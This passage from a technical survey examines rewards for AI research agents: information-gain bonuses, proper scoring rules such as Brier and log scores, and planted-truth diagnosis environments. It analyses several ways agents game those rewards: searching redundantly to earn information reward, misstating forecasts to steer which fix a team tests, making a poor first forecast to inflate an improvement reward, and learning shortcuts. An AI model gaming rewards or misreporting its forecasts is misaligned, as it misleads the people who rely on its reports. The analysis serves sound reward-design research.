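Whether a developer should want the bonus to cancel depends on what is wrong with the reward for results. If a good final result is the goal and the agent just learns too slowly, a cancelling bonus is the safe choice because it can give earlier feedback without changing the goal. But if later runs will reuse the same data and code, knowing the cause is part of what the team wants, and a cancelling bonus will still leave clipping as the best-rewarded choice. The verifier should then reward the knowledge without subtracting that reward later. This requires the developer to choose $\lambda$, which means deciding how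 much a bit of information about this cause is worth to later projects.

A bonus that adds up to zero over each attempt also helps less with GRPO than with some other algorithms. Basic GRPO gives each attempt a single score, which the bonus doesn't change, so it has no effect on training. The bonus can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps, and then the deduction that cancels it at the end has to count against the earlier steps too.

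Auzina and colleagues replace every negative belief change with zero, so gains and losses no longer cancel in the middle of an episode either. Suppose the error-prone diagnostic test, run three times, gives a right reading, a wrong one and another right one. The agent's belief in the true cause goes from 25% to 45%, back to 25% and up to 45% again. The changes of +0.85, −0.85 and +0.85 bits add up to 0.85. With the negative change set to zero, the agent is rewarded for 1.70 bits, although its belief is the same as after the first reading. This method still gave the most stable training among the variants they compared, and their penalty for long games limits how far an agent could exploit it. Values of 0.05 and 0.1 for the weight $\lambda$ worked well, while larger ones made the final model worse.

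### When search agents earned more by searching more

The strongest evidence against adding information rewards comes from search agents, which answer questions by looking up documents. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared four training methods using the same code and 9,000 training questions. Search-R1 rewards only the final answer. IGPO adds a reward after each search, based on the change in the log-probability that the policy gives to the correct answer, similar to the one Auzina and colleagues use. The other two methods credit individual steps by comparing attempts.

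The table shows average accuracy on five sets of test questions. The formats are two ways of writing the commands that call the search tool.

| Model and format | Final answer only | With information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, XML | 45.5% | 29.7% |

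Rewarding only the final answer was the most accurate of the four methods in three of the five settings. The information reward was never the most accurate and did very badly in two settings. Zhao and colleagues attribute the 29.7% to the base model's weak ability to use what it reads, which makes the probability it assigns to the correct answer a poor measure of what a search has found.

With Qwen3-8B and the Hermes format, the agent rewarded for information performed almost as well as the agent rewarded for results, but it searched 2.99 times per question instead of 1.72. In a separate analysis of the same agents' searches, about 40% of the documents it retrieved had already appeared in an earlier search, compared with 4% for the agent rewarded for results. Zhao and colleagues explain that when an attempt ends in a wrong answer, the reward for the answer is close to zero, so the information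 reward determines what the model learns. An agent can then earn a high reward by searching more, whether or not it answers correctly, as one would expect from a bonus that does not cancel.

*CIGPO* (2026), another method for agents that read evidence over several turns, gives a sense of how large these rewards can be. Attempts that ended in a correct answer had an average total information gain of 4.06, while those that ended in a wrong answer still averaged 2.10. Some of the difference may be because the correct attempts were more often on easier questions.

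Another part of Zhao and colleagues' study shows a weakness of rewarding results. For 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, the document collection that most such studies use lacked some of the evidence needed to answer them. The agent rewarded on results still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing, and training reinforced whatever searches it had made on the way. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training method did. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the questions with missing evidence from training, the information reward led to slightly higher accuracy on the completed collection, 47.9% against 46.1%. The ranking of the two rewards therefore depends on details of the environment, and looking up a fact is in any case a simpler task than designing an experiment.

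Information gain can also guide training without being part of the reward. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to decide which half-finished attempts to continue, so that more of the training budget goes to promising searches. After training, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were more accurate and generally made fewer searches. But this method also needs the correct answer to measure the gain.

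### Closer to real research

Outside games and document search, the available examples use information gain to guide an agent without training it. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores a data set without starting from a research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it. The system measures Bayesian surprise by asking the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after it sees the result.

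Suppose the model answers "true" in 8 of 10 samples beforehand and in 1 of 10 afterwards. The system adds one imaginary vote for each answer, so its estimate starts at 9/12, or 0.75. Pooling the old and new votes then gives 10/22, or 0.45. Because the estimate has crossed one half, the system counts the hypothesis as surprising. If 3 of the 10 later samples had been "true", the pooled estimate would be 0.55 and the hypothesis would not count, even though most of the later answers were "false". A tree search then uses more of its budget on lines of inquiry that have produced surprises, while still trying new ones.

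On 21 data sets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses each, the system found 5 to 29% more surprising hypotheses than other search strategies. Agarwal and colleagues also showed more than 500 hypotheses to people with relevant expertise, who were surprised by about two-thirds of those that had surprised the model. A negative result can earn full credit, because the measure treats the absence of an expected effect the same as the presence of an unexpected one. However, the measure scores experiments by their results rather than by how good a choice they were beforehand.

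The example closest to machine-learning research is a 2026 Stanford University student project, Zheng's *Learning to Explore Through Information-Directed Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*. Zheng prompted Gemini 3.1 Flash to choose its actions by estimating how many bits of information each would reveal. One task was KernelBench, where the agent rewrites a neural network's code to run faster on a GPU. Over 50 problems, an agent that reasoned and reflected in the usual way achieved an average speed-up of 1.22 times. An agent that picked the action with the highest estimated expected information gain about the solution reached 1.30 times, and one that also valued information about which methods of investigation work reached 1.52 times.

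On one problem, this third agent began by trying to combine a whole computation into a single GPU program. After about 40 failed submissions, it changed strategy, moved only the most demanding part to custom GPU code, and made the program 6.11 times faster. The failures were informative about the strategy even though none produced a faster program. However, the agents differed not only in whether they considered information but also in their instructions and in the written notes they kept about their beliefs. The model also estimated the bits itself, and Zheng warns that language models find such estimates difficult. She suggests training agents on the objective as a next step.

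None of these groups has trained a model on EIG in real machine-learning research. Their training runs involved animals, diseases, secret words and document searches. One large advantage of using AR-BED in research would be that its verifier can score a proposed experiment without running it, but this also means that no real result would correct the verifier's probabilities. Estimating how often a bug in an optimiser would produce a mismatch on the diagnostic test is much harder than judging whether a horse is a mammal, which GPT-5 can do with confidence. Rewarding expected information in research therefore first requires a model that predicts experimental results well.

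## Can agents be rewarded for predicting results accurately?

The second alternative to rewarding results is calibrated prediction, in which the verifier scores the probabilities that the agent states before each run. This requires only experiments with clear results, not a list of hypotheses or a planted truth. The agent can earn as much from a failed experiment as from a successful one if it expected the failure.

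### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a rule as *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, and *strictly proper* if every other report gets a worse expected score.

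The Brier score is strictly proper. If the agent gives an event a probability of $r$, its loss is $(r-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that really believes the probability is $p$ can expect a loss of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The agent's reported probability $r$ affects its expected loss only through the term $(r-p)^2$, which is zero when the agent reports the probability $p$ it actually believes. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that halving the learning rate will remove the loss spike. If it reports 25%, its expected loss is 0.1875. If it reports either 0% or 50%, its expected loss is 0.25.

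The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual result. Its expected value is $p\log r + (1-p)\log(1-r)$, which is also highest when $r = p$. The main practical difference between the two rules is the penalty for confident mistakes. The Brier loss in this form never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so an agent that gives 0% to a result that then occurs gets an infinite penalty.

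Some rules that seem natural are not proper. Suppose the verifier uses the plain distance between $r$ and $y$ instead of its square, and the agent believes an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.42, but reporting 100% lowers it to 0.30, so training would teach the agent to exaggerate. Rewarding the agent only for naming the more likely result has a different flaw, because a forecast of 51% then gets the same reward as one of 99%.

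If the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, the verifier scores what the agent knew beforehand, and an accurate forecast of failure receives nearly the full reward. When a proposed change doesn't help, an agent that gave it a 10% chance of helping receives 0.99, while an agent that gave it a 90% chance receives 0.19.

### When the agent chooses what to predict

The argument for honesty applies when the question is fixed. A research agent also chooses its experiments, and the term $p(1-p)$ in the expected loss depends on that choice. An honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0 on a result it is certain of and 0.25 on one it gives a 50% chance. The agent can therefore raise its reward by running experiments whose results it already knows.

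This table shows an honest agent's expected loss and the expected information gain (EIG) for each experiment in the loss-spike example. The agent predicts whether the spike will disappear or, for the diagnostic test, whether the two calculations will match.

| Experiment | Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | EIG about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the gradients | 100% | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
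| Halve the learning rate | 25% | 0.19 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Diagnostic test, always right | 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Diagnostic test, wrong 10% of the time | 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

When the cause fully determines the result, the expected logarithmic loss equals the expected information gain (EIG), so the agent is penalised more for more informative experiments. For the error-prone test, the loss also includes 0.47 bits of noise. Training the agent on these forecasts would teach it to clip the gradients, as would rewarding it for removing the spike. Reversing the sign of the score wouldn't help, because the agent would then earn the most reward by making false forecasts.

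If the training environment assigns the experiment, the agent can't improve its score by choosing one whose result is easy to predict. All the attempts in a GRPO group face the same question, so $p(1-p)$ is the same for all of them, and their scores differ only in how accurate the forecasts are. But this training doesn't teach the agent which experiments to run.

An agent can also improve its score by misreporting its forecasts when a team uses them to choose what to test. Suppose a team asks an agent how likely each of two fixes is to work, tries the one with the higher forecast, and scores only that forecast. The agent believes that fix A has a 60% chance of working and fix B a 5% chance. If it says so, the team tries A, and the agent's expected Brier loss is 0.24. If it says that A has no chance, the team tries B, and the expected loss falls to 0.0475. The false forecast about A adds nothing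 to the loss because the team never tests A.

Scoring rules for such cases are called decision scoring rules. Boeken and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that scoring rules cannot, in general, guarantee correct forecasts about actions that no one takes. One remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen and divide its score by that chance. If the team tries B one time in ten, B's score is multiplied by ten on those occasions, so on average both forecasts count in full whatever the agent predicts. This makes the reward noisier and requires the team to run some experiments that nobody wanted. An agent that also writes the list of candidates could still fill it with experiments whose results are obvious in advance.

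Another remedy is to reward the forecaster partly for how well the chosen action turns out. Boeken and colleagues prove that adding a suitably scaled proper score can make such a reward strictly proper. For a research agent, this would bring back part of the reward for good results.

### Scoring the change in a forecast

The foregone-conclusion trap has a more direct repair, which is to separate the question the agent forecasts from the experiment it chooses. The environment fixes a target $\theta$, such as the cause of the loss spike. The agent gives a probability for each possible cause, runs an experiment of its choice, and then gives its probabilities again. The reward is the improvement in its score. With the logarithmic score and a true cause $\theta^\star$, the reward is

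$$r = \log_2 p(\theta^\star \mid y, \xi) - \log_2 p(\theta^\star)$$

If the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the average of this reward over causes and results equals the experiment's expected information gain (EIG). Clipping the gradients was the safest choice before, but it now earns no reward, and the error-free diagnostic test earns the most. Auzina and colleagues used the same belief-change reward in guessing games, but with negative values set to zero.

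The choice of scoring rule still matters. For a yes-or-no target, the expected improvement in the Brier score is

$$p(1-p) - \mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')] = \mathrm{Var}(p')$$

where $p'$ is the forecast after the experiment. An experiment is therefore worth more if its possible results would move the forecast further apart. For several causes, the Brier loss adds up the squared errors for all of them. With four equally likely causes it starts at 0.75, and both the error-free test and halving the learning rate reduce it to 0.5 on average. The Brier score therefore ranks the two experiments equally, while the logarithmic score prefers the test.

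This reward depends on whether the agent uses the result properly, unlike an EIG that the verifier computes from its own probabilities. Suppose the diagnostic test is wrong 10% of the time but the agent believes it is wrong only 1% of the time. The agent then becomes too confident after each reading, and its average reward falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32. An agent that ignores the reading receives no reward. The same reward can therefore train the agent both to choose experiments and to use their results, although information self-locking could still slow the learning.

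This fix again requires a known answer, which can be a planted truth or the result of another experiment that the environment withholds. The agent must also report its first forecast honestly, because it could increase its reward for improvement by making that forecast deliberately poor.

### Forecasting 96,000 biological hypotheses

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a data set in which the target to predict is a withheld experimental result. It contains 96,000 training hypotheses, split equally among three fields. In the first field, each hypothesis is that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a certain line of cancer cells. In the second, it is that a line of cancer cells needs a certain gene to grow, and in the third, that a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

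The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and gives the probability that the withheld result supports the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses in each field are supported. A forecaster that always says 50% has a Brier loss of 0.25.

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B using GRPO's basic comparison within each group, with a reward of 1 minus the Brier loss. One version stated a probability immediately, and another reasoned first. For a third version, the classifier, they replaced the model's text output with a single number and trained it on the logarithmic score. They tested all three on 6,000 further hypotheses.

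The table splits the Brier loss into two parts. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate hypotheses that turn out to have support from those that don't. The loss is approximately 0.25 plus miscalibration minus resolution. The last column gives the loss after a simple correction of the probability scale. Igoe and colleagues fitted this correction separately for each field, using hypotheses with known answers.

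| Forecaster | Brier loss | Miscalibration | Resolution | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3, untrained, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, untrained, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3, trained, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.192 |
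| Qwen3, trained, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.206 |
| Classifier | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.171 |

Neither frontier model beat the constant forecast overall. Both could distinguish likelier hypotheses from less likely ones, but their probabilities were too low on average. This underestimation may partly reflect background knowledge of biology, since only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene-and-cell-line pairs met the criterion for support before Igoe and colleagues balanced the data. Claude Opus 5 did beat the constant forecast on genetic variants (0.202), where the published record consists mostly of positive findings. Telling the models to start from 50% slightly improved their calibration but made them worse at distinguishing likelier hypotheses from less likely ones.

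The correction also makes the benefit of training look smaller. The classifier's loss was 0.100 lower than Claude Opus 5's before the correction and 0.029 lower after it. The trained model that reasoned first was slightly worse than the corrected Claude Opus 5. Most of the apparent advantage over frontier models therefore came from learning the right probability scale, though the classifier also learned to separate hypotheses better. The correction needs past results from the same kind of experiment, which a new line of research may not have.

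Training on two fields did not produce good forecasts in the third. The classifiers had a loss of 0.254 on the drug hypotheses, 0.234 on gene dependence and 0.299 on genetic variants, so only the one tested on gene dependence beat a constant forecast of 50%. They kept much of the improvement in calibration but almost none of that in resolution. The calibration may have carried over only because the right average was 50% in every field and the classifiers had learned to centre their forecasts there. Learning to forecast honestly in general would not be enough for AI research, and an agent would also need training on AI experiments.

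The split between training and test data was also imperfect, because the withheld result in 53% of the genetic-variant tests had appeared as evidence in the training data. Removing all such cases from the tests changed the trained models' average loss by at most 0.005, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the gains.

A model could make accurate final forecasts without learning the right amount from each result. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's stated odds with the change in how often such hypotheses had support. The untrained model without reasoning changed its odds about eight times too much, on a logarithmic scale. Training almost removed this overreaction. The classifier, which had the lowest Brier loss, still reacted more than twice as strongly as it should have. Random variation in the answers exaggerates the overreaction of the models that write out a probability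 but does not affect the classifier.

### Good forecasts did not produce good choices

Igoe and colleagues then tested whether better forecasts lead to better experiments. For 512 test hypotheses in each field, they hid the results of all 16 related experiments and let each method repeatedly choose which result to see next.

In the simplest method, a model read the hypothesis and the candidates and picked the experiment whose result would most change its belief. The alternative computed the EIG of each candidate from forecasts. A separate model, trained on real results, wrote one imaginary result in which the candidate experiment found the effect it was looking for and one in which it didn't. The classifier estimated how likely the experiment was to find the effect, and what the probability of the main hypothesis would be after each imaginary result. If $s$ is the chance of finding the effect,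 $p$ the current probability of the hypothesis, and $p^+$ and $p^-$ the two revised probabilities, then

$$\mathrm{EIG} \approx H(p) - s\,H(p^+) - (1-s)\,H(p^-)$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits. For example, suppose $p$ is 50% and the experiment has a 40% chance of finding its effect. If finding it would raise the probability to 80% and not finding it would lower it to 30%, the experiment is worth about 0.18 bits.

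| How the first experiment was chosen | Average information gained |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 bits |
| By asking a model, best of those tested | 0.062 bits |
| By EIG, using real results from the training data | 0.131 bits |
| By EIG, using imaginary results | 0.155 bits |

When Igoe and colleagues asked models directly to choose an experiment, the trained model that stated its forecasts in text chose no better than the others. Training had made it a much better forecaster, but it did not apply that skill when choosing. Its forecasts helped only when a program used them to calculate the value of each candidate experiment.

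Rewarding a research agent for calibrated predictions may not change which experiments it chooses. If it doesn't, the developer has to either compute expected information gain while the agent is working, which takes five model calls per candidate here, or reward the choice itself. Igoe and colleagues did not try rewarding the choice, so their study doesn't show whether a reward for the improvement in a forecast would have closed the gap.

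The EIG method's advantage of 0.155 over 0.062 bits is also partly due to the measurement. The same classifier chose the experiments and measured the information gained, so the EIG method was maximising its own score. A better test is how quickly the classifier's belief moved towards the correct answer. On that measure, the EIG method needed 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice, but was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. In the drug field, the best EIG and frontier methods were statistically tied on information gained.

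### Forecasting AI experiments

For machine-learning research, the closest example of training on a proper score concerns GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a neural network's calculations. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, to predict how fast a proposed kernel would run compared with a reference version. The model reads the code and assigns a probability to each of eight ranges of speed-up. Kernel searches produce the training data as a by-product, and a slow kernel is as useful an example as a fast one. Khan and colleagues left out kernels that failed to run or gave wrong results.

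They compared a reward for naming the correct range with two that added a proper score, either the Brier score or the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS penalises probability more when it is further from the correct range. An honest forecast remains the best strategy under the combined rewards, because the range the model truly considers most likely also has the best chance of being correct.

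| Reward in training | Speed-up recovered | Calibration error | Error in predicted speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correct range | 81.6% | 0.410 | 0.761 |
| Correct range and CRPS | 81.8% | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| Correct range and Brier | 84.9% | 0.335 | 0.773 |

"Speed-up recovered" is how close a search gets to the fastest available kernel when it measures only the candidates the model ranks highest, averaged over several budgets. The Brier reward improved this figure by two points, but that may be noise, because the untrained model's score had a standard deviation of almost four points across three repeats. Even after training, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about a third on average.

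The effect on confidence was clearer. After training on correct answers alone, the model was often confident about kernels whose speed it got badly wrong. With the Brier reward, the predictions it was more confident about had steadily smaller errors. An agent needs its confidence to match its accuracy in this way to decide which forecasts to trust and which experiments to run.

Khan and colleagues also used the Brier-trained model in a real search. This search proposed four times as many kernels as an ordinary search but measured only the quarter that the model ranked highest, so both used the same number of GPU measurements. The search with the model found a faster kernel on three of six tasks and an equally fast one on a fourth. On the other two, its kernels were 5% and 7% slower.

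Predicting how whole research ideas will turn out is harder. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing methods from a conference paper did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods and gave it a tool that searches earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without this training. They counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places, so independent coin tosses would score only 25%, but the paper describes 52% as chance level.

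On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, the trained system was right on 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts on 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. The system's accuracy on unpublished projects was 63.6%. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a model can appear to forecast well when its training data already contained the outcome. The unpublished projects rule this out, and the main test reduced the risk by including in each pair at least one idea from after the model's training data ended.

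*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at predicting which research ideas will be more successful. It proposes using the smaller models as reward models for research agents, but does not test them in that role.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) put a forecaster inside a working research agent without training it. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs instead of one. A language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The researchers used comparisons because language models had been unreliable at predicting the actual scores.

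The test covered 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours of GPU time for each attempt. A score of 0 matches the worst result any agent obtained, and 1 matches the best published result. Choosing candidates at random gave an average score of 0.684, and choosing them by comparison gave 0.711. A version that first ran small pilot experiments reached 0.729. Running every candidate and keeping the best at each step would have given 0.748, if the extra computing time were not counted.

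The pilot version started slowly because the pilots used up GPU time, but it had overtaken the other methods by the end. The pilots were worth running because they helped the agent choose a program, even though they produced none to submit. This supports the case for informative experiments within a single 24-hour project, where the agent benefits from the information before the final score.

However, these systems look for the candidate most likely to win rather than the most informative test. In the loss-spike example, a perfect judge of what will work would always choose to clip the gradients. An accurate probability is also not enough to identify a useful test. An accurate forecaster gives a 50% chance both to a match in the diagnostic test and to the sixth decimal of the loss being odd, which is uninformative. The two can be distinguished only with separate forecasts for each possible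 cause.

### Do an agent's explanations improve forecasts?

Research agents usually explain why they expect an experiment to work. If an explanation is at least partly true, another forecaster should predict the result better after reading it. A verifier could then reward the agent for that improvement, much as it would reward the agent for an experiment that improved the forecast of a fixed target.

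*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 336 planned changes to machine-learning models. Of these, 120 were small controlled experiments, 72 involved predicting whether molecules are active in toxicity tests, and 144 used tabular data. A language model forecast the effect of each change from a description alone, from the description plus the agent's explanation, and from the description plus an explanation written for another case. The researchers fixed the forecasts and the main tests before seeing the results.

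They could not confirm that explanations made forecasts more accurate. In the toxicity experiments, the average error was 0.0206 with only the description, 0.0204 with the agent's explanation and 0.0202 with the borrowed one, on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1. However, the explanations made repeated forecasts agree more closely. The average difference between two forecasts of the same result fell by 64.5% with the agent's explanation and by 59.1% with the borrowed one. A developer who treated agreement between forecasts as a sign of quality would have rewarded explanations that had not been shown to improve accuracy.

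The borrowed explanations in this part of the study came from the same task and the same change, with a different random seed. They may have contained nearly the same information as the correct ones, so it is not surprising that the two kinds gave similar results. But neither kind was clearly better than no explanation. In the controlled experiments, where the borrowed explanation was about a different change, the correct explanation led to smaller errors than the borrowed one on one of the two measures. The correct explanation's advantage over the description alone was not statistically clear, and the forecaster's ranges for the result became much less useful.

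A technical problem weakened the test on data in tables. The program that extracted predictions from the explanations produced empty summaries for 78 of the 144. When Ning, Li and colleagues later gave a smaller forecaster the full text of every explanation, its accuracy still did not improve detectably.

The forecaster could use a good explanation when it got one. In 40 artificial tasks, the planned change was to add squared terms to a model, which helps only if the underlying relationship is curved. A note that correctly described the relationship reduced the forecaster's average error from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points, and a false note increased it to 8.2. The agents' own explanations may therefore have added too little true information to what was already in the description. In this study, a reward based on them would have been mostly noise.

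The agents also rarely expected failure. In the controlled experiments, they stated a direction for 111 changes and predicted an improvement in 109 of them. They were right 65 times, and always predicting an improvement would have been right 64 times. A proper score can give full credit for correctly predicting a negative result, but training would first have to teach these agents to expect more of their ideas to fail.

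## Can agents be rewarded for finding the right cause?

The third alternative to rewarding results is rewarding correct diagnosis. The builder of a training environment hides a cause in it, the agent investigates on a limited budget, and the verifier compares the agent's final answer with the hidden cause. An experiment that improves nothing can still help the agent earn the reward if it brings the agent closer to the right answer.

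*TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) explains why simulators make it easier to train agents to diagnose causes. Finding out why a real system changed can require costly expert work, and the answer may still be uncertain. With a simulator, the builder picks the cause first and then generates the data it would produce. The agent's task is still difficult, but its answer can be checked by comparing it with a stored label.

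### How a failed fix can earn the reward

In the loss-spike example, the agent can now also run an experiment that raises the numerical precision, which removes the spike only if low precision caused it. The agent may run two experiments and must then name one cause. It receives a reward of 1 for the right cause and 0 for any other.

Suppose bad data caused the spike. The agent runs the diagnostic test and gets a match, so the cause is either the learning rate or the data. It then halves the learning rate, and the spike stays. This rules out the learning rate, so the agent names bad data and earns a reward of 1. A reward for removing the spike would have given both experiments 0.

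If the agent names the right cause in two of a group's four attempts and a wrong one in the other two, the average reward is 0.5. Under basic GRPO, every step of a successful attempt, including the failed fix, gets an advantage of +0.5.

| Experiments before the answer | Chance of naming the right cause |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Clip the gradients | 25% |
| Halve the learning rate | 50% |
| Halve the learning rate, then raise the precision, whatever the first result | 75% |
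| Diagnostic test, then a fix that separates the two remaining causes | 100% |

As with Good's theorem, no one has to measure the information separately, because the agent needs it to name the right cause before the episode ends. But a model that is weak at both choosing and interpreting experiments could still get stuck in information self-locking. Training also reinforces lucky guesses, and an agent that runs no experiments guesses the right cause a quarter of the time.

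### Keeping guesses and shortcuts from paying

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) introduces 27 families of planted-truth environments with 178 difficulty levels. The environments range from classic puzzles, such as finding a counterfeit coin, to simulated physics and chemistry.

For each case, a program randomly draws a hidden system, such as a faulty circuit or a buggy computer program. The agent sees the goal, the experiments it may run, its remaining budget, the results so far and the complete scoring rule. When it commits to an answer, the verifier scores it 1 or 0. Some answers can be written in many ways, so the verifier compares what they do. For example, it applies a proposed rule about number triples to all 1,000 possible triples and runs a proposed program repair on every input. Filters remove cases that the allowed experiments cannot settle.

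In one of the easiest levels, exactly one of 32 samples is contaminated. The agent can test any group of samples together to learn whether the contaminated one is among them. It has five tests, and five yes-or-no results can distinguish at most $2^5 = 32$ cases, so it has to split the remaining samples in half each time.

Before admitting a level, Lorup ran scripted programs on 64 cases. The level had to meet three conditions:

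- The *oracle* succeeds in at least 75% of cases. This program doesn't know the answer. It keeps track of every hypothesis that fits the results, runs the experiment that splits them best, and answers when one is left.
- The strongest plausible policy that doesn't reason from the evidence succeeds in at most 25%. In some families, this policy reads causes off existing data without intervening.
- Each known shortcut, such as giving the correct answer to a different case, succeeds in at most 35%.

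The loss-spike task would fail this gate if its builder listed "halve the learning rate, then guess" as a shortcut, because that shortcut finds the cause half the time. With $m$ equally likely causes, one experiment with two possible results raises the chance of a correct guess from $1/m$ to at most $2/m$. The builder would need at least six causes to bring the shortcut's success rate below 35%.

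All 178 levels passed the gate. On the 92 levels of the easier "core" set, the best shortcut reached 33% and the best policy without deduction reached 19%. But the gate can only test shortcuts that someone has thought of, and even a shortcut that stays under the limit can affect training.

### Right answers without well-chosen experiments

Lorup also tested choosing experiments separately from interpreting them. A program ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order, regardless of the results, and then applied the oracle's analysis. It solved 98 to 100% of the core cases that involved telling rival mechanisms apart, but only 2 to 28% of the rule-induction cases, where the agent has to work out a hidden rule about number triples by testing examples.

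Rewarding a correct answer to the first kind of problem therefore rewards good analysis. An agent that runs every experiment and reads the results well will earn the reward, even if it gives little thought to what to run next. Rule induction also rewards choosing experiments well, because a fixed set of examples is rarely enough to distinguish all the possible rules. Most of the other families with a reported figure fall between these two.

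The number of experiments an agent is allowed can determine which skill an environment rewards. In the loss-spike example, an agent with three experiments can run the diagnostic test, halve the learning rate and raise the precision in any order, and it can always identify the cause from the results. With two experiments, no pair chosen in advance identifies the cause more than 75% of the time, so to do better the agent has to use the first result to choose the second experiment.

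Another option is to score agents directly on which tests they choose. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in robot software, assigns each test a cost and compares agents with a procedure that calculates the probabilities exactly. It also includes controls that separate choosing a test from predicting what a given fault would look like.

Poor analysis can hold an agent back even when it runs enough experiments. On Lorup's harder levels, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B took almost the same number of turns and ran similar numbers of experiments on most levels, but Flash succeeded 3.9 times as often. Lorup attributes the difference mostly to what each model inferred from similar evidence, though Flash also had a larger reasoning budget.

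### What training on planted truths achieved

Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter model in two ways, on different tasks, so the results don't show which way is better. The first was *expert iteration*, in which the model attempts many cases and is then trained to imitate its own successful attempts. Later rounds also included some successful attempts by larger models. This method can teach the model to imitate a failed fix if the attempt ended in the right answer, but the model learns nothing from unsuccessful attempts.

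On new cases from the twelve puzzle-like families used in training, success rose from 9.0% to 14.8%. Part of the gain came from the model following the required format more often. Across all the families compared, the share of episodes that ended because the model gave no valid command fell from 9.0% to 1.6%. The largest gain was in finding the contaminated sample, where success rose from 33% to 80%, but the original model had ended 59% of those episodes without a valid command. Success in the other eleven families rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

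There is little sign that the model learned to choose better experiments. Lorup names five families in which running every experiment in a fixed order mostly fails. In two of them, rule induction and a task about gene-knockout-style networks, the model solved no core cases before or after training. The other three belong to a group of physics simulations in which success stayed at about 1%. Expert iteration trains a model to imitate successes, and here there were almost none at the levels that counted.

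In one family, training strengthened a shortcut on questions about the joint effect of several causes. These questions call for an intervention, but the model answered from existing data instead in 5 of 23 episodes before training and 19 of 24 afterwards. Its success rate across the whole family barely changed, from 11.1% to 13.9%. The shortcut gives an acceptable estimate in only 7 to 16% of cases, well under the 35% limit, but that was close to the model's own success rate on this question. A shortcut can therefore succeed about as often as careful work while the model is still poor at careful work. Lorup suggests keeping an attempt for training only if the agent ran the experiment that the question requires.

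The second method was online reinforcement learning, which also learns from failed attempts. Lorup applied it to simulated laboratory work outside the 27 families. In each case, a laboratory claims that a treatment has an effect. The agent receives the data, a budget and the laboratory's rule for judging claims. It analyses the data and first decides whether to retain, revise or reject the claim, or to call the evidence insufficient. It then plans and runs a replication before giving a final decision.

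The verifier here checks the final answer and recomputes every analysis the agent cites. It also checks that the agent used the right experimental unit (for instance, cages rather than single animals if the laboratory assigned treatments to whole cages), that it excluded only the data it should have, and that each decision follows from the results. A replication that doesn't find the claimed effect can earn the full reward if the agent draws the right conclusion from it.

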